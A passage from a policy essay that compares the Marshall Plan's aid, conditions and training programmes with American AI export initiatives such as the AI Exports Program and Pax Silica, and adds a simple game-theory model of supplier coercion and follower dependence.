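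The timing fits the argument. Western Europe stabilised its prices about four years after the Second World War, whereas after the First, France's inflation lasted eight years and Germany's hyperinflation came in the sixth year. But Europeans in 1948 also remembered what those inflations had led to, and that memory would have pushed them towards compromise even without American money. Crafts finds the argument plausible in theory but hard to prove.

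### What the conditions changed

De Long and Eichengreen credit the terms of the aid more than its amount. Many European politicians distrusted markets after the Depression and were used to wartime controls. They argue that the Plan moved these politicians' governments towards balanced budgets, free prices and open trade, and that the governments built large welfare states on that base.

De Long and Eichengreen describe several cases of direct American pressure. Vincent Auriol, the French president, recorded that in 1948 Washington held back France's counterpart funds until a new government promised to keep moving towards a balanced budget. French officials were outraged, but they raised taxes. West Germany waited for some of its money until the state railway had cut its spending to match its revenue. Britain lost its allocation for timber after the government started building public housing.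 De Long and Eichengreen also say that Washington pressed the Labour government to slow its nationalisations, although Crafts thinks Washington never seriously tried.

The Italian case suggests the opposite. Martinez (2024), in *It's not about the money*, cites research by the historian Chiarella Esposito showing that Italy used its counterpart funds largely for its own policy of holding down inflation, although the Americans wanted more jobs and investment. The Bank of Italy had adopted tight money before the Plan began. Italy achieved the financial stability that Washington had asked for, but mainly because its own leaders wanted it, and wanted it more than the Americans did.

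De Long and Eichengreen use Argentina to suggest what might have happened without the Plan. In 1950 Argentina was still about as rich as the large countries of continental Europe. President Juan Perón had held down farm prices to benefit workers in the cities. Farmers produced less, exports fell, and foreign currency became scarce. The government rationed it, giving priority to supplies for existing factories, so little was left for new machinery. By 1960 Argentina's income per head was less than two-thirds of the French or West German level. De Long and Eichengreen think Western Europe in 1947 was at least as likely as Argentina to follow this course, given its militant workers, its habit of controls and its years of economic nationalism.

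Argentina shows that the danger was real, but one country's experience cannot show that American aid averted it elsewhere. Spain, which Crafts discusses, is a useful comparison because the Plan left it out. It still opened its economy in 1959, with help from the International Monetary Fund, and its annual growth in income per head was then almost one percentage point higher until the mid-1970s. On this evidence, countries could liberalise without the Plan, but they did so later.

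A delay of several years can still be expensive. Crafts cites an estimate that economic integration had raised European incomes by nearly 20 per cent by the mid-1970s, and he considers trade perhaps the most important way the Plan had a lasting effect. If the Plan's payments union produced only a tenth of that gain, it raised incomes by as much as the Plan did through investment. Nobody knows the right fraction, which is why estimates of the Plan's total effect vary so much.

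De Long and Eichengreen also noticed that the economies grew fastest where Washington had the most influence, with West Germany first, France and Italy next and Britain last. They offer this only as an intriguing pattern. It is weak evidence for the leverage view because it involves only four countries, and West Germany also had the furthest to recover.

They conclude that support for markets was already widespread in Western Europe and that the Plan "at most tipped the balance". Crafts draws a similar lesson from later World Bank loans with policy conditions attached. The success of those loans depended mainly on politics inside the borrowing country, and the lenders did best when they picked governments that already wanted to reform.

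This kind of evidence is little help in judging political influence. Suppose a French government raises taxes after Washington withholds its francs. Washington may have forced the decision, or merely supported one that the government had already made. The figures for taxes, inflation and growth are the same in both cases, so we can distinguish them only by using records of what ministers wanted beforehand.

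### Training and machines in Italian firms

The Plan also paid for European managers, engineers and workers to visit American factories. James Silberman, the American official who conceived the programme, later claimed with two colleagues that firms commonly raised their productivity by 25 to 50 per cent after a study tour. But nobody at the time had compared these firms with similar ones whose managers stayed at home. Crafts was sceptical about the programme's results, and a study he wrote with Stephen Broadberry found no effect on productivity growth in the British industries that took part. Many British managers thought American methods unsuitable, workers had the power to resist change, and weak competition let inefficient firms survive.

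*The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) made the first proper comparison for Italy. In 1951 American officials invited small and medium-sized manufacturers in five Italian regions to apply for management training in the United States, subsidised loans for American machines, or both. That December, after the applications were in, Washington unexpectedly cut the budget because the Korean War was taking more of its money. It restricted the programme to one province in each region, chosen as typical of the surrounding area.

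This created something close to an experiment. Of 6,065 eligible firms, 3,624 had applied. Giorcelli (2023), in *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US*, reports that 809 of them had asked for training alone and 1,625 for training and machines, but that after the cut only 146 of the first group and 386 of the second got what they had asked for. The other firms in each group had looked much the same before the cut but were in provinces it excluded. Giorcelli used balance sheets from five years before the programme to fifteen years after it to compare the firms that got the help with those that did not.

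The managers went in groups of fifteen to twenty and stayed for four to six weeks. They visited plants whose products would sell in Europe and whose scale a European firm might reach within ten years. The Americans taught them to set standard procedures, manage and motivate workers, and keep improving their production methods. For the next three years, American experts visited the Italian firms to see whether they were using the new methods.

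The training had large effects. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*, a summary of the published study, 90 per cent of the firms that sent managers were still in business fifteen years later, against 68 per cent of those that missed out. The participating firms' productivity, meaning output after allowing for labour and capital, rose by 15 per cent within a year relative to the comparison firms. The gain reached 49 per cent after fifteen years and was still growing.

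Machines alone had a smaller effect. In a draft of the study, Giorcelli (2016) estimated that firms that received only machines became 8.7 per cent more productive within five years and 19.8 per cent within ten, after which the gains levelled off.

The firms' later behaviour helps to explain the difference. More than 90 per cent of the trained firms adopted the American practices within three years and were still using them after fifteen. They maintained their machines regularly, kept track of orders and trained their staff. As their results improved, they found it easier to borrow and invested the money, so the training eventually led them to buy their own equipment. Firms that had received only machines invested more when the machines arrived but did not sustain the increase.

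Firms that received both training and machines also gained more than the two separate effects added together, presumably because a machine is worth more in a factory that keeps it in good repair.

Giorcelli's comparison is most reliable between firms that applied for the same type of help. Firms chose what to apply for, so those that wanted training may have differed from those that wanted machines, and she had to match similar firms to compare the two kinds of help. The machine loans mainly helped companies that were already productive. The weakest firms tended not to apply for anything, and the new methods hardly spread to firms outside the programme. Fifteen years later, 88 per cent of the managers who had made the training trip still worked for the same company.

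The terms of the machinery loans also mattered. Martinez compared three American loan schemes for Italian firms. One Marshall Plan scheme allowed firms to buy only American machinery, imposed strict paperwork and delivered up to a year late. Its borrowers showed no measurable gains. A later scheme, which delivered on time and let firms adjust their orders, worked best. Martinez matched similar firms, whereas Giorcelli could use a budget cut to make comparisons, so his results are less certain than hers. They do suggest that machinery can disappoint partly because the supplier's rules prevent buyers from getting what they need.

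Giorcelli also thinks the training worked because Europeans could pick the methods that suited them instead of copying American firms wholesale. That would support the consent view, but her evidence for it comes from reports by participating firms, not from the experiment. The experiment also cannot show whether the training made Italy a more willing ally, because it compares firms that went with firms that missed out, and any change in Italian foreign policy affected both groups equally.

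Know-how can outlast the political relationship that provided it. In the 1950s the Soviet Union supplied China with machinery for 156 large industrial projects and trained engineers and supervisors for them. The alliance had broken down by the early 1960s, but Giorcelli and Li found in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* that the know-how had permanent effects.

### Roads, harvests and votes

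Training cost only about 1.5 per cent of the Plan's spending. Most of Italy's aid went into public works, where it seems to have had a larger effect than De Long and Eichengreen's averages suggest. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2023) gathered records of 14,912 reconstruction projects across Italy's 91 provinces for *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development*. American officials classed 77 per cent of Italy's roads and 44 per cent of its railways as unusable after the war, although Western European railways as a whole may have recovered by 1946.

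If officials favoured provinces with good prospects, simply comparing provinces that got more money with those that got less would be misleading. Bianchi and Giorcelli therefore used the Allied air raids of 1944 and 1945, which supported armies on the ground and so followed the front line rather than the local economy. Provinces that were bombed more often had more damage and later received more grants, so part of the difference in aid came from the bombing and was unrelated to a province's prospects.

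Provinces that received more reconstruction money increased their output of major crops by between 10 and 20 per cent. Output of fruit that spoils quickly tripled, while output of nuts, which keep well, showed no clear change. This is the pattern one would expect if better roads were the cause. In these provinces, the number of farm workers also fell by 21 per cent, tractor use rose fourfold, and more small firms opened.

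The bombing might have changed these provinces in other ways, but the gains in farming began only after the first American-funded works were finished, nearly ten years after the first raids. A more serious limit is that the same money might achieve less where the old roads are still usable. Destruction gave the worst-hit provinces a chance to redesign their networks, and the most heavily bombed fifth spent 80 per cent of their grants on new infrastructure, compared with 2 per cent in the least bombed fifth. The study also compares provinces with one another, so it cannot show how much richer the Plan made Italy as a whole, or whether it tied Italy more closely to Washington.

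Another study of Italy, de Vries and Cremaschi's *Domestic Consequences of International Financial Aid*, does look at politics, but only at the local level. It compares the home towns of candidates who narrowly lost and narrowly won in the 1948 election. The losers' towns received more Marshall money per head. Narrow losers needed to keep up a local reputation, whereas narrow winners depended on party leaders and steered money to party strongholds. Communists who had narrowly lost lobbied especially hard for the funds, even though their party had denounced the Plan.

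In later elections, the losers' towns gave more support to the Communists and less to the Christian Democrats. American money seems to have helped the politicians there whom Washington was trying to keep out of power. De Vries and Cremaschi compare towns with different local patrons, so they cannot say how Italy would have voted without aid. But their result is a reason not to assume that voters credit the donor.

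### What this suggests for AI

These findings concern small factories and farm roads in the 1950s, so they apply only loosely to AI, but they give a government reason to doubt that buying hardware is enough. A hospital system that receives a cluster of advanced chips still needs people to maintain the cluster, clean up patient records, and decide which tasks to give a model and how to check the results. If the Italian pattern holds, training those people may matter as much as the chips, and each would make the other more valuable. AI may weaken the pattern, because a good model can do some of the teaching. Chips become outdated faster than machine tools did, which makes it more important that the buyer can afford and choose replacements.

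Training is also the part of the package that a supplier cannot take back. The United States could cancel an Italian firm's next loan, but the firm's managers would keep what they had learned. A supplier that wants leverage therefore has a reason to rent out computing power and teach as little as possible. But the trained Italian firms went on to invest more, so a supplier that wants prosperous customers has a reason to teach them.

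The argument about small sums also applies to AI, within limits. Suppose a health ministry wants to merge its hospitals' records to use AI for diagnosis, but the hospitals object because the change will cost them $50 million. A foreign grant of $25 million halves the cost the ministry has to impose on someone, and may be enough to get the reform through. If the ministry never wanted the reform, the same grant will probably pay for a pilot project and some new computers, and the hospitals will keep their separate records.

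## American AI programmes compared with the Marshall Plan

A health ministry that wants American AI can choose from 33 packages that the US Commerce Department is promoting abroad. It will normally have to pay, perhaps with an American loan. The United States has also signed a declaration with about twenty other governments on securing the supplies that AI depends on, and has proposed a few hundred million dollars of aid to go with it. In judging whether these programmes resemble the Marshall Plan, it matters more whether the other countries get money and a say in the terms than whether the motive is commercial, because the Marshall Plan helped American exporters too.

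### How the exports programme works

The exports programme dates from 23 July 2025, when President Trump launched his AI Action Plan and issued Executive Order 14320. The plan's three parts were removing regulation, building data centres and power supply at home, and exporting American AI. According to CyberScoop, the order's aims included getting American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide and securing "our continued technological dominance". According to AGORA's copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan also called for leading American open-weight models because of their "geostrategic value", but let developers decide whether to release any.

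The Commerce Department launched the programme on 21 October 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. That month Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) reported that companies accepted into it would get federal loans, government investment and faster export licences. The formal terms, in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), committed the government to much less. Groups of companies could ask for loans, guarantees, equity investment or insurance against political risk, but selection would not ensure any of these, or even an export licence. Selected groups would get at least one of four benefits: introductions to foreign officials, a place at promotional events, priority in licence reviews, and referrals to federal lenders,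 which would apply their own rules.

Each package must cover five layers:

1. Hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, networking and cloud services.
2. Systems for preparing and labelling data.
3. AI models.
4. Security for the models and systems.
5. Applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming.

An American company without a foreign parent must lead each group. It has to name a target market, but it doesn't need a buyer.

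The department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of the value of its hardware comes from manufacturing in the United States. Suppose a package includes $150 million of chips and $50 million of servers and networking equipment. If half the value of the chips and $20 million of the other equipment counts as American, the total is $95 million, or 47.5 per cent, which is $7 million short. The department may ask the group to change suppliers, but can still approve the package if it thinks approval would serve the national interest. Some groups may need that flexibility because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan.

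The rules are stricter for Chinese models than for models from allied countries. A model's owner must normally be at least 51 per cent American. An open-weight model from an allied country can also qualify if an American company adapts, secures and supports it, but the department will not accept open-weight models from "countries of concern", mainly China.

In exceptional cases, the department also allows a foreign "national champion" to be the main supplier of a package's hardware and cloud services, or to supply its models, but only in a package for the company's own country. In *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), the Berlin think tank GPPi gives the example of the French firm Mistral supplying the models for a package sold in France, with American partners providing the other layers.

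By the end of June 2026 the department had 78 applications. Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times what the department had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). But former Commerce officials told Politico it was far fewer than expected, according to GPPi. On 16 November the department announced the first 33 groups, led by nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Their selection did not come with an export contract, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). The department now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

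American commercial diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). A second round, which opened on 30 November, lets companies apply with a specific foreign deal and supply only the layers that deal needs.

Microsoft has little need for the US government to introduce it to foreign governments. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the programme could end up approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. A Marshall grant, by contrast, could pay for a machine that France lacked the dollars to buy. The exports programme will come closer to the Marshall Plan in this respect if it finances projects that private lenders have turned down.

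### What Pax Silica's members have signed

The State Department runs Pax Silica separately from the exports programme. Its founders signed a non-binding declaration on 12 December 2025. The Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists them as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. The declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, opens with a "shared commitment to advance mutual prosperity". The members aim to secure supply chains from minerals through chips to data centres and the energy they use.

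When India signed the Pax Silica declaration in February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, presented it as a defence against coercion. He said allies were being "forced to choose between their sovereignty and their prosperity" (ANI, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). Others suspect that the members might use coercion themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some have called the group a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

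The European Union, Taiwan and Canada started as guests in Pax Silica (Elcano Royal Institute, *Pax Silica*). On 25 June 2026 the Commission signed the declaration for the EU, saying that the initiative would strengthen supply chains and create opportunities for European business (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Germany and the Netherlands were among the other new signatories that week. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) then listed 21 names, including the EU and the United States.

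On the same day, 35 countries signed a separate Declaration on AI Opportunity, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The Marshall agreements also covered domestic policy, including budgets and trade barriers, but the governments that accepted those clauses received grants in return, and most needed the money badly. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026) lists what Washington offered at the June summit: $50 million of foreign assistance, a platform called Pax Pass to speed up shipments of valuable AI goods, and a training programme with Stanford University.

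On 15 November, ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security and resilience of technology. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The EU, the Netherlands and Germany did not sign.

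Funding for these programmes is uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In August it invited bids for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, for which it proposed up to $50 million. But the public listing for the Panama project showed estimated funding of zero, and Bureaucracy Times, in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), could not establish how much of the $250 million had been approved or spent. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* looks to investors such as Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirati fund Mubadala. If they provide most of the capital, America's partners will be paying for much of an American-led programme.

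### The two programmes beside the Marshall Plan

| | Marshall Plan | American AI Exports Program | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the plan | European governments, under strong American pressure | American-led groups of companies, whose packages the Commerce Department approves | Governments sign joint declarations at meetings the State Department convenes |
| Who pays | The United States, mostly through grants | The buyer, perhaps with American credit | Members and investors, with some American aid proposed |
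| Who divides the benefits | The OEEC recommended shares and the ECA decided | Buyer and seller, within the limits of American export licences | No settled procedure |
| What the leader gives up | About $13 billion and, later, some export sales | Officials' time and possibly cheap credit | Little so far |
| What the recipient must do | Meet policy conditions, publish accounts and get approval to spend counterpart funds | Pay, and obey the contract and any licence conditions | Cooperate on supply chains |
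| Who ratifies it | Congress voted the money each year; governments signed agreements | Nobody ratifies it; the buyer signs a contract | Governments sign, but the text does not bind them |
| How a member leaves | After up to nine months, keeping goods already delivered | By ending the contract and replacing whatever the supplier runs | By ceasing to take part |

The biggest difference is who pays. Even if Congress provides the whole $250 million for the Pax Silica Fund, the fund would equal less than 2 per cent of the Marshall Plan's cost, before adjusting for more than seventy years of inflation.

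American credit would help buyers, but much less than a grant would. Suppose the health ministry chooses a package for $100 million and borrows the money, repaying it in ten equal annual instalments. At 6 per cent interest, it repays about $136 million in total. If a federal lender charges 3 per cent, it repays about $117 million, saving $19 million. Under a Marshall grant, the United States would have paid the $100 million, and the hospitals' payments would have become counterpart funds.

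Buyers such as Germany and Qatar can pay for chips without a grant. The lack of grants matters more in poorer countries, and GPPi expects much of the exports programme to target large markets where Chinese firms are already established, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. For Kenya, a downloadable Chinese model may well cost less than an American package on easy credit.

Evidence from Italian factories suggests that training may matter as much as finance, but the Commerce Department lists workforce training as an optional part of an application.

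The Qatari deal of 23 November shows how much the flow of money can differ from that of the Marshall Plan. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes it as allowing exports worth tens of billions of dollars. Washington will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, with up to 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 for American-operated data centres in Qatar. American officials will monitor the security conditions, which cover physical and remote access and checks on customers. The deal follows a May 2025 economic partnership that includes Qatari investment in the United States.

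So Qatar is paying for access and also investing in the supplier's economy, and American firms will run two-thirds of the computing power if both parts of the quota are filled. Qatar will still own a large number of chips, and its businesses may be able to rent computing power from the American data centres nearby. As a rich gas exporter, it could have spent its money elsewhere, although no other supplier offers quite the same chips. Qatar may have consented to its deal more freely than Italy did to the Marshall Plan, though the terms are much less generous.

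The row on drafting matters nearly as much, because a recipient that helps write a plan, as the Europeans did in 1947, can change its purpose. Under the exports programme, companies design the packages and American officials decide which ones serve the American national interest. A foreign government sees the packages when they are ready to sell. It can negotiate the contract, but it had no formal part in deciding the programme's purpose.

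The second round could give buyers more influence, since each application concerns a specific deal. A government following the approach that Brookings calls modular sovereignty could ask for American chips and security software and run its own models on them. Pax Silica's working groups may also give members some influence over American plans. But the OEEC's members had a reason to negotiate every year because they had billions of dollars to divide. The working groups will need similarly important decisions to make if they are to be more than discussion forums.

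Leaving Pax Silica looks easy on paper, although a draft State Department letter would have discouraged members from joining rival groups. Leaving a cloud contract can be much harder, since a hospital must move its data, replace its software and retrain its staff while still treating patients. Supporters of the exports programme sometimes count this as an advantage. The Washington Examiner op-ed *America has a plan to win the AI export race* describes a health ministry's choice of vendor as a choice of governance that becomes "nearly impossible to reverse once the infrastructure is in place". This is a good argument for Washington to move quickly, but it also gives the ministry a reason to insist, before signing, on data it can move and models it can run elsewhere.

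### Customers or partners

The best-known version of the charge that these programmes are ordinary sales is *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), which the London think tank Chatham House published within a week of the Action Plan's release. It begins with the difference in scale. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance, while the EU's planned gigafactories and France's own projects might together provide 2 per cent of global computing supply. To Chatham House, the officials behind the plan seemed to assume that allies could not find the capital, infrastructure or talent to deploy AI widely by themselves, and would lack the political will to avoid depending on the United States. They therefore treated other countries as a market that either America or China would supply with every layer of the technology. Chatham House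 compared the likely result to the long dominance of Microsoft Office.

Chatham House also found little in the plan for allies to do together. The plan left room for cooperation on export controls but did not call for global collaboration on AI safety or security. But Chatham House suggested that if American companies released good open-weight models, countries such as Britain could build on them without upsetting Washington.

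This criticism predates Pax Silica, which has given some allies a forum and common aims, but it still fits the exports programme fairly well. GPPi contrasts Pax Silica's "language of partnership" with the programme's message to buy American.

Administration officials reply that foreign buyers will get the best technology available, from a supplier they can trust. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has described the programme as deploying American systems "built on trusted hardware, secure data, and world-leading innovation". William Kimmitt, who oversees it, said in a U.S. Department of Commerce release, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), that continued American leadership in AI depended on exporting it to allies. The quality argument is strong for buyers who need the most advanced AI, because American companies make the leading models and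 chips. It is weaker for a clinic that needs a cheap model to summarise patient notes, since a downloaded Chinese one may do that well enough.

Supporters also answer that allies can bring their own companies. The Washington Examiner op-ed gives the examples of a German cybersecurity firm, a Japanese maker of data-centre equipment and a British cloud provider, and concludes that allied governments need not choose between their own champions and the American offer. The department's rules only partly support this. The German firm could be the main supplier of security in packages for any country. The British provider could be the main supplier of hardware and cloud services only in Britain, and only if officials made an exception. The Japanese firm could join a group selling anywhere as long as it was not the largest supplier in the hardware layer.

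European companies including Nokia, Ericsson, SAP and Siemens showed some enthusiasm for the programme when the department asked for comments in 2025. They could win business in countries where they would struggle to sell a complete system alone, so "suppliers" describes them better than "customers". But Washington gives little help to allies that want to sell their own cloud services or closed models abroad and must compete with the American companies that dominate those markets.

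GPPi offers two interpretations of the programme and suspects that the truth is a mixture of both. The administration may have no clear idea of what it wants and be leaving the strategy to industry, or it may be deliberately using exports to deepen other countries' dependence on American technology. Even if officials have no plan for using that dependence, industry could still deepen it, because companies have their own reasons to make it hard for customers to leave.

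### Can buying be a form of consent?

A purchase can pass the tests of consent better than Marshall aid did. A ministry with bids from American, Chinese and French suppliers has better alternatives than Italy had in the winter of 1947. It can bargain over price, training and where its data will go. If it owns the chips and holds a copy of the model, it can also leave the supplier without losing everything. A government may prefer a sale to a gift because it can pay its bill and owe the supplier nothing further.

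This requires competing suppliers, and Washington created the exports programme largely to win buyers away from one of them. GPPi says the United States might let a country have restricted parts of the AI stack only if it buys American technology for the rest. A government that wanted the best American model would then have to take an American cloud and American applications too. That would be coercion if the country already relied on access that Washington had promised it.

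Even a country that freely buys an American hospital system has agreed only to a price and a service contract, not to report dangerous AI incidents or stop its companies from reselling chips. The executive order was meant to spread American standards and governance models along with the products, and it may do so. When assessing a package, the Commerce Department considers whether its security measures fit American cybersecurity standards or comparable frameworks. The buyer gets those standards with the software and may never discuss them. It will also have no vote when they change, whereas Cripps could get an interpretative note added to the Marshall agreement before Britain signed it.

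Governments can also buy things or sign agreements that many of their citizens oppose. The Philippines belongs to Pax Silica, and tens of thousands of people there have protested against a plan for a large technology hub. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, compares the size of the site to about 3,000 football fields. The government's signature still stands despite the protests, as France's did in 1948 despite the Communist vote. But a project this large needs land and local cooperation for many years, so such opposition could make the agreement hard to carry out.

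Membership has not protected governments from American decisions about chips either. Singapore was a founder of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Four days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries that American officials consider unusually likely to let chips reach China, but it exempts companies with American parents.

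## Whether an AI supplier can bind itself not to cut off access

Singapore's experience points to a problem for any government that agrees to rely on American AI. The government may have good alternatives when it signs, but fewer each year as its hospitals and ministries build their work around the service. Its consent therefore depends on a promise that the supplier will not exploit this dependence. A small game with made-up numbers helps show when a supplier has an interest in keeping that promise.

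### When restraint pays

Each year a follower country chooses between relying on a leader's AI and using its own. Its own AI is worth 6 a year whatever the leader does. The leader's AI is better, so relying on it is worth 10 a year if the leader treats the follower well, but only 2 if the leader squeezes it by raising the price, demanding political favours or cutting the service. The leader earns 5 a year from a follower it treats well and 9 in a year when it squeezes. After a squeeze, the follower leaves for good, and the leader earns 1 a year from the little trade that remains.

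If p is the chance of a squeeze in any year, relying on the leader is worth 10(1 − p) + 2p, or 10 − 8p, to the follower on average. This is at least as good as the 6 it gets from its own system as long as p is no more than one half. The threshold is one half because relying gains the follower 4 over its own system in a year without a squeeze and loses it 4 in a year with one.

The leader gains 4 by squeezing (9 instead of 5) and then loses 4 in every later year (1 instead of 5). Its discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 next year is worth to it now, so the later losses are worth 4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ + ... = 4δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as squeezing when this total is at least 4, which requires δ to be at least one half.

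Leaders may fall short of the one-half standard even though most treasuries discount next year's money by only a few per cent, because the discount factor must also allow for the chance that the people deciding will no longer be there to suffer the losses. Suppose a president values next year at 90 per cent of this one and has an even chance each year of leaving office. The president's discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, so the president gains by squeezing even if the country loses a great deal.

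The result also depends on the follower staying away. If it comes back after one year, the leader gains 4 now and loses only 4δ later, so any leader that prefers money now to money next year does better by squeezing.

### A follower that cannot leave

If the follower's own capacity is worth 1 instead of 6, a squeezed follower never leaves, because it still gets 2. The leader can then take 9 every year instead of 5, and it gains nothing from restraint, however patient it is. The same holds whenever the follower's capacity is worth less than 2. This is a strong argument for a country to build some capacity even if it hopes never to use it. A system worth 6 is worse than the leader's, which is worth 10, but having it gives the leader a reason to keep providing that 10.

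Many countries could leave eventually but not at once. If the leader can squeeze for n years before the follower's own system is ready, it gains 4 in each of those years and loses 4 in each year after that. Restraint is then worthwhile for the leader only if δⁿ is at least one half.

| Years of squeezing before the follower can leave | Lowest discount factor at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
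| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| It can never leave | None |

Large data centres and the skills to run them take years to build, so the middle rows are the realistic ones for AI. A leader has to be much more patient than the first calculation suggested.

### What economists have proved about coercion

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, study a similar problem in a model of the whole world economy. They assume one hegemon and, in the basic version, many identical smaller countries. Firms in each country combine a service from the hegemon with a home-made substitute. Their example is payment systems. The hegemon's service improves as more countries use it, while the home service improves only with use at home. Events follow a fixed order:

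1. Every government sets policies for its own firms, such as subsidies for the home service or limits on the foreign one, and cannot change them later.
2. The hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The firm must pay and adjust how much it uses each service, or lose access to the hegemon's.
3. Firms accept or refuse, then produce with the services they still have.

The hegemon asks for as much as each firm will accept. With the numbers from the game, it would take 4 of the 10 and leave the follower with 6, no better than going alone. The follower may end up worse off, because using the foreign service has kept its home service from improving. If the home service is worth only 5, the hegemon can take 5. In the basic model, governments foresee this, so each one bars the hegemon's service and subsidises its own. The hegemon loses all its power, and every country is worse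 off than if nobody had been able to make threats.

A hegemon can avoid this outcome by committing in advance to take only a small share. If it takes a tenth of the 10, the follower keeps 9 and has a reason to use the service, and the hegemon gets 1 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that both sides are better off if the hegemon commits to a small enough share. They suggest that bodies such as the World Trade Organization serve this purpose, which gives the leader a self-interested reason for the institutional binding in Ikenberry's theory.

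But their proof assumes that the hegemon will keep its commitment. In the model, it makes its demands only once, and without the commitment it would take everything it could. In the repeated game, the hegemon may keep its promise because it could lose later business by breaking it, but the game also shows when this reason is too weak. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation is an extreme result. In their more general model, countries only tend to move away from what the hegemon controls. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) adds that Clayton and colleagues do not examine where in the trade network a hegemon gets its power to do lopsided damage.

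Their findings are more encouraging about how much protection a follower needs. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, explain that power grows disproportionately as a hegemon nears complete control of an input, so a hegemon with 95 per cent control has far more power than one with 85 per cent. A standard formula for substitutable inputs shows why. Suppose that when one supplier raises its price by 1 per cent relative to its rivals, its sales fall by about 3 per cent relative to theirs. Losing a supplier that accounts for 95 per cent of spending then makes the input about 4.5 times as expensive. At 85 per cent it becomes 2.6 times as expensive, and at 75 per cent twice as expensive. The first ten points of diversification therefore reduce the price increase by about three times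 as much as the next ten.

Clayton and colleagues say their reasoning applies to AI, but their estimates cover other sectors. They find that American power depends heavily on financial services and Chinese power almost entirely on manufacturing. In AI, the rival's 10 per cent also has to be available to the follower. Chips that Huawei sells to Chinese data centres, for example, do not help a Dutch hospital.

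### Four years promised, one year funded

The Marshall Plan shows that a promise can be worth relying on even if it is legally weak. Europeans had reason to be wary of relying on American help in 1947. President Truman had ended Lend-Lease, the wartime supply programme, about a week after Japan's surrender in August 1945, and Britain had to negotiate a $3.75 billion loan before the end of the year. The United Nations relief agency, UNRRA, ended its European work in 1947 after Washington declined to keep paying for it. Governments could use such relief to feed people, but relying on it to build a power station would have been rash.

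The Marshall Plan was announced as a four-year programme, but Congress voted the money annually and had said explicitly that it promised nothing. A project that took all four years needed three renewals. If each renewal had a 90 per cent chance of passing, the project had a 73 per cent chance of full funding. If each had a 50 per cent chance, that fell to about 12 per cent. Congress could keep its annual vote and still make the aid worth planning around, as long as renewal was likely. Renewal was more likely because Congress had debated a four-year programme in public and created an agency to run it, American farmers and manufacturers were selling into it, and the Soviet threat remained.

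Marshall Plan funding did shrink over time. For example, Washington cut a training programme for Italian firms. But if Congress had voted against further funding, Europeans would have lost only the next year's goods. Losing an AI service can stop work already under way, so the same chance of interruption is more serious with AI.

### Chip caps and the H20

American rules on AI access have changed much faster than Marshall aid did. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and eighteen close allies could have advanced chips almost without limit, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could have almost none. The remaining 120 or so countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 leading chips by default through the end of 2027, or more if their governments signed security agreements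 with Washington. The Commerce Department issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and set 15 May 2025 as the date for companies to begin complying with most of it.

The tiers did not follow existing alliances. Ten members of the European Union were in the top tier and the other seventeen, including Poland, were in the middle tier. The European Commission objected at once. Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were also in the middle tier.

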